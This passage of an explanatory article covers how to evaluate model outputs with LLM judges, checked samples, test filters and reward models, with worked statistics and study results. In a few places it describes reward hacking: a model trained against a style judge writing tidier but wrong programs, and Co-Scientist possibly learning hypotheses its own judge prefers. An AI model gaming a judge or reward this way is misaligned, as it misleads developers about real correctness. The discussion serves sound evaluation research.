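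These problems had simpler tests than current benchmarks, but the re-examination of SWE-bench Verified found that wrong patches still passed its tests. The ceiling disappears only if f is zero, as it almost is for a Lean proof of the right theorem. Better tests lower f, but the gain depends on which mistakes they catch. If they miss the mistakes a model makes most often, more attempts will keep producing wrong answers that pass.

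Stroebl and colleagues also found that wrong programs that passed the original tests followed requested naming and layout conventions less often than correct ones, so style gave some evidence about correctness in this case. A judge could use style to choose among passing programs. But if developers trained a model to satisfy that judge, the model could learn to write tidier programs without making them correct.

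## How can a few checked answers be combined with many comparisons?

Many of the failures described so far go unnoticed unless someone checks at least some of the answers. Even a few hundred checks can help a developer find out which way of judging works better on a task, correct a judge's results, remove bad candidates before comparing the rest, or give the judge a good answer as a guide.

### Testing both methods first

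The most direct way to choose between comparison and absolute judgement is to try both on answers whose correctness is known. If the goal is to select correct answers, the best test items are pairs with one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares the answers in each pair and also scores each one separately. The developer then counts each method's errors, with one error for preferring the wrong answer and half an error for a tie.

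The number of pairs required depends on how far apart the methods are. If their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and each method judges its own set of n independent pairs, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 80% accuracy from 74% takes about 770 pairs per method, or 1,540 in total. Larger differences take far fewer pairs. About 65 per method would be enough for the judge with the unsteady standard in the drift example, whose accuracy was 92% when comparing and 74% when scoring. The steady judge, whose accuracies differed by less than two points, would need roughly 5,000. A gap that small rarely matters, so the developer could choose the cheaper method.

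Testing both methods on the same pairs at least halves the number of answers to check. It often saves more, because only pairs on which exactly one method is right help show which method is better. If only comparison is right on 11% of pairs and only scoring is right on 5%, about 350 pairs are enough. But pairs from the same problem provide less information than the same number from different problems. With ten pairs per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between the results for any two of them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.2 = 2.8. The 770 pairs become about 2,150, from 215 problems.

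Small tests can mislead in other ways too. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed 49 pairs of chatbot responses that GPT-4.1-nano had scored one at a time, using GPT-5's scores as the truth. GPT-4.1-nano's scores tied in 23 pairs and gave the right order in 22 of the other 26, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish 80% from 74%. Of the 22 correctly ordered pairs, 18 included a response from a model set up to be "unhelpful". GPT-4.1-nano ordered four of the remaining eight untied pairs correctly.

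A fair test also gives both methods the same budget and uses the complete procedure. In Landesberg's study, comparison did better on single pairs but worse when the judge had to choose among four responses. The test items should also resemble the real ones, which is difficult when only some kinds of answer are easy to check. Mahdavi and colleagues' judge became much better at marking proofs after training but hardly improved on problems with numerical answers.

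### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a model has written 10,000 solutions and a judge accepts 62% of them. The true share of correct solutions may be quite different. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data, uses a small random sample of checked answers to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. With N judged solutions and another n that experts have also checked,

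estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j − (1/n) Σ (f_i − y_i).

Here f is 1 if the judge accepts a solution and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the N unchecked solutions and the second covers the n checked ones.

Say experts check 400 solutions and find that 200 are correct. The judge accepts 190 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so it counts 50 too many, or 12.5% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 62% − 12.5% = 49.5%. Its 95% margin of error is

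1.96 · √(σ²_{f−y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where the σ² terms are the variances of f − y and f. This comes to 4.0 percentage points. The 400 checks alone would give 50%, with a margin of 4.9 points, and it would take about 590 checks to reduce that to 4.0.

With a poor judge, this correction can make the estimate less precise than one based on the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about two thirds, which reduces the margin to 3.7 points, as if the experts had checked about 700 solutions.

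Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, no unbiased method that combines them in this way can make n checks worth more than

n/(1 − ρ²)

checks, however many solutions the judge reads. In the example, ρ² is 0.45, so the 400 checks can never be worth more than about 730. The team also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. A judge that is no better than the model it evaluates can therefore at most double the value of the checks.

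A judge that often agrees with the truth may still not reduce the number of checks needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of its solutions at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time. Its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they save no checks.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for multiple-choice questions and for experts' comparisons of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it stayed below 2 in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge. The savings can be larger when checking is much easier than solving. For instance, the limit rises from 2 to 20 if the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model.

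The sample has to be random, or at least typical of the other solutions. If the experts check only short solutions, the correction may be wrong for long ones. The method also corrects only the average. In the example, it shows that about a quarter of the accepted solutions are wrong but not which ones, so it doesn't help anyone choose among them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. In the simplest version of this idea, the share of correct solutions is

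(share accepted − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate).

The judge in the example accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, which gives (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 49%.

### Correcting comparisons

The same correction works for comparisons. If f records whether the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, and y records whether A's answer is really better, the formula estimates how often A's answer is better.

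Sood proposes another way to estimate this, which uses the checked answers to turn differences between scores into probabilities. With z as the difference between the judge's scores for two answers, the fitted curve is

P(first answer is better) = 1/(1 + exp(−βz)).

In Sood's data, where scores run from 0 to 1, β was 4.26. A lead of 0.1 therefore means a 60% chance of being better, and a lead of 0.5 means 89%. Averaging these probabilities over many prompts gives A's estimated win rate.

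Sood argues that the judge was better at ordering answers than at measuring them, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's but ordered 73.6% of pairs correctly. The 73.6% figure excludes ties, and it falls to 64.1% if each tie counts as half right. Two sets of normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on the order of about 63% of pairs, so the two results describe much the same ability.

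Checked answers can also show whether a feature such as length is a distractor. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for a judge's preference for length helped on LLMBar, where the human labels were not skewed toward longer answers. On Nectar, a set of questions with seven answers each, longer answers did rank higher. There, the method found 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. GPT-4 produced the Nectar rankings, so they may be skewed toward longer answers too.

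### Checking first and comparing second

When choosing among candidates, a check is most useful before the comparisons begin. The developer runs a reliable test on every candidate, discards those that fail, and has the judge compare the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar "hybrid verifier" that runs tests and then asks a trained judge about qualities such as style and safety. When the tests are incomplete, the judge still needs to consider correctness, because some candidates that pass will be wrong.

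Suppose a model writes 16 programs, two of which are correct, and the judge prefers a correct program to a wrong one 80% of the time. The table shows how often a knockout with one vote per match returns a correct program after different tests. When three programs remain after the tests, one chosen at random skips the first round.

| Result of the tests | Programs left | Correct programs left | Random pick is correct | Knockout winner is correct |
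|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 63% |
| Reject 8 of the 14 wrong programs | 8 | 2 | 25% | 74% |
| Reject 12 of the 14 wrong programs | 4 | 2 | 50% | 86% |
| Reject 12 wrong programs and 1 correct one | 3 | 1 | 33% | 69% |
| Reject 12 wrong programs and both correct ones | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With the better tests, the knockout takes three comparisons instead of 15 and succeeds much more often. The 86% is probably optimistic, because wrong programs that pass the tests are likely to look more like correct ones. If the judge's accuracy on the remaining programs dropped to 65%, the knockout would return a correct program 70% of the time, which is still more often than with no tests.

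The last two rows show the damage from a test that rejects correct programs, such as one that requires a list in alphabetical order when the task allows any order. If the better tests wrongly rejected each correct program with the same independent probability, comparing all 16 programs without tests would work better once that probability passed about 42%. But these rejections are unlikely to be independent, since both correct programs may well return the list in the same order. If the two programs always passed or failed together, the threshold would be about 27%.

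One precaution is to discard programs only for failures that no correct program could have, such as a crash on a valid input. A program that fails a doubtful test can stay in the tournament, and the judge can use the test result as one piece of evidence. If every candidate fails the same test, the test may be wrong.

Checkers often reject correct mathematical answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) collected 750 answers to 250 problems. Answers to these problems are hard to check automatically because the same answer can take several forms. The table compares some of the checkers they tested.

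| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest set of rules | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best set of rules | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| AI model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model with a low cut-off | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model with a high cut-off | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The problems come from an existing benchmark that includes some questions because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them, so checkers should make fewer errors on ordinary problems. Even so, a pass from the best set of rules is strong evidence that an answer is correct, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. At its low cut-off, the reward model instead rejects few correct answers but accepts nearly half of the wrong ones.

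### Combining a checker with a reward model in training

Tao and colleagues combined the two kinds of signal in a training method called HERO. The checker first divides a model's answers to a question into accepted and rejected ones. The reward model then ranks the answers within each group. With r as an answer's score from the reward model, and the minimum and maximum taken within the group, let

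u = (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min).

A rejected answer gets a reward of −α + 2αu, and an accepted one gets 1 − β + 2βu. Suppose α and β are both 0.1. Three rejected answers that the reward model scores 2, 4 and 6 get rewards of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and two accepted answers with scores of 3 and 7 get 0.9 and 1.1. The accepted answer with a score of 3 gets a higher reward than the rejected one with a score of 6. As long as α + β is less than 1, every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one, whatever their scores. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary more.

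The formula for u also solves the problem of the missing zero point, because subtracting the lowest score removes the arbitrary constant from each question's scores. The checker separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the reward model only ranks the answers within each group.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of test problems that are easy to check and two that are hard to check. GPT-4o marked the answers to the hard-to-check problems by comparing them with reference answers.

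| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

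HERO had the highest average in every row. It also had the highest averages with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, but beat the better of the two single rewards by only 2 to 6 points. When the training problems were hard to check, using the checker alone left the Qwen model slightly worse on the easy test problems than before this training, as one would expect if the checker was rejecting many correct answers.

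Unlike GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, HERO can also learn from questions on which the checker rejects every answer. The best of the rejected answers gets an above-average reward and so becomes more likely, which CoRPO was designed to prevent. Yet Tao and colleagues found that grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. Some rejected answers may have been correct, and some wrong ones may have been useful steps towards a correct answer.

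This effect can be large even when α is small. The version of GRPO in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of three rejected answers with rewards of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the best one therefore gets an advantage of 1.22, and a smaller α would not change that.

Later work combines checks and comparisons in other ways. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a change to an AI agent's skills by comparing an attempt that uses the change with a control attempt. If an exact check is available, the reward is 1 only when the new attempt succeeds and the control fails. If the new attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the control independently succeeds 50% of the time, the average reward is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a system for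 robots that adds a learned preference to a reward calculated by a program. According to the survey, such combinations add information only if each part passes its own tests and the developer resolves any disagreements between them.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

A checked answer can also guide the judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models compare pairs of chatbot responses, with a reference answer from the stronger GPT-4o for most of the questions. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human annotators, averaged over five data sets and separately for a set of misleading pairs from LLMBar.

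| Instructions to the judge | All data sets | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| PREPAIR (analyse each response separately, then compare) | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| Write a reference answer, then compare | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Compare, with GPT-4o's reference answer | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| Choose the response more similar to the reference | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| Use the reference to check facts and completeness | 79.1% | 74.9% |

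Giving the judge GPT-4o's answer as a reference, without much guidance, helped very little, and hardly more than a reference the judge had written itself. Most of the improvement came from telling the judge how to use the reference. The team's prompt reached 73.7% without a reference, and adding the reference with instructions for using it raised that by 5.4 points.

The annotators chose the better response, so these figures measure agreement with people rather than correctness. The best prompt also discouraged content that went beyond the reference, which may be sensible for a chatbot but could count against a correct proof that uses a different method.

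With references, the judges also agreed with each other more often, in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%. This is an improvement if the reference is right, but a wrong reference may lead all the judges to make the same mistake, which a majority vote will not correct. The evidence on proofs is mixed. A reference solution made Ma and colleagues' grader more accurate, but Mahdavi and colleagues found that adding a reference proof and marking scheme did not help their judges choose better proofs.

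### Turning comparisons into criteria

*SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to improve absolute judgement. Several AI models answer a question, and the judge compares their answers to find the important differences. It turns these into criteria with weights totalling 100, then uses the criteria to score each new answer separately. The judge also receives a baseline answer and its evaluation, which help keep the scores steady.

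With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, accuracy rose from 57% with ordinary scoring to 65% with criteria drawn from different models' answers. Adding the baseline answer raised it to 70%. Criteria that the judge wrote without comparing answers gave 61%, and criteria drawn from several answers by a single model gave 60%, so comparisons seem to help only when the answers differ enough. The complete method raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for three other judges.

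Once the criteria exist, each new answer needs only one judgement, so the number of judgements does not grow with the square of the number of answers. However, Wang and colleagues designed the method for evaluating chatbots in general, and nearly half of SCAN's questions are about writing or role play. The gains may be smaller when only correctness matters. A developer with some checked answers could try drawing the criteria from differences between correct and wrong ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

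### Checking a tournament against known answers

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents, uses comparisons on scientific questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It proposes hypotheses, compares them in a tournament, and revises them. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that goes up after a win and down after a loss. Laboratory experiments can test only a few of the hypotheses, and only after the tournament has ranked them.

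In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ratings reflect correctness by giving the system difficult GPQA questions, which have known answers. They grouped its responses into rating bands 50 points wide and calculated the share of correct responses in each. Some bands might contain more easy questions than others, so they also had Gemini 2.0, the model behind the system, answer every question 32 times to measure its accuracy on the questions in each band. Responses with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated response to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. In a separate analysis, higher-ranked responses to the same question were also more accurate on average.

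The check shows that the ratings carry some information about correctness when a question has a definite answer. But the system also revises its responses, so the 78.4% does not show how much the tournament contributed. Comparing that figure with the accuracy of a random pick from the same responses, and with that of the most common answer, would separate the tournament's effect from that of revision.

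It is less clear how well the ratings work for new hypotheses. The team also tested the system on 200 examples from recent biology papers, where it had to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without seeing it. The published evidence here concerns an agent that reviews ideas one at a time, so it reflects absolute judgements rather than tournament results. On GPQA, a correct idea had a 63% chance of getting a better review score than a wrong one. On the biology papers, the chance was only 52%, barely better than guessing, though it rose to 60% when another agent guided the reviews. These results suggest that success on GPQA may not carry over to open research questions.

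The distinction matters because Gottweis and colleagues also use Elo ratings as evidence that hypotheses improve as the system spends more time on them. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings. But feedback from the tournament guides the revisions, so the system could also be getting better at writing hypotheses that its own judge prefers. Repeating the GPQA check at each stage of revision would help show whether this is happening. If ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers stayed the same, the higher ratings would not be evidence of better hypotheses.
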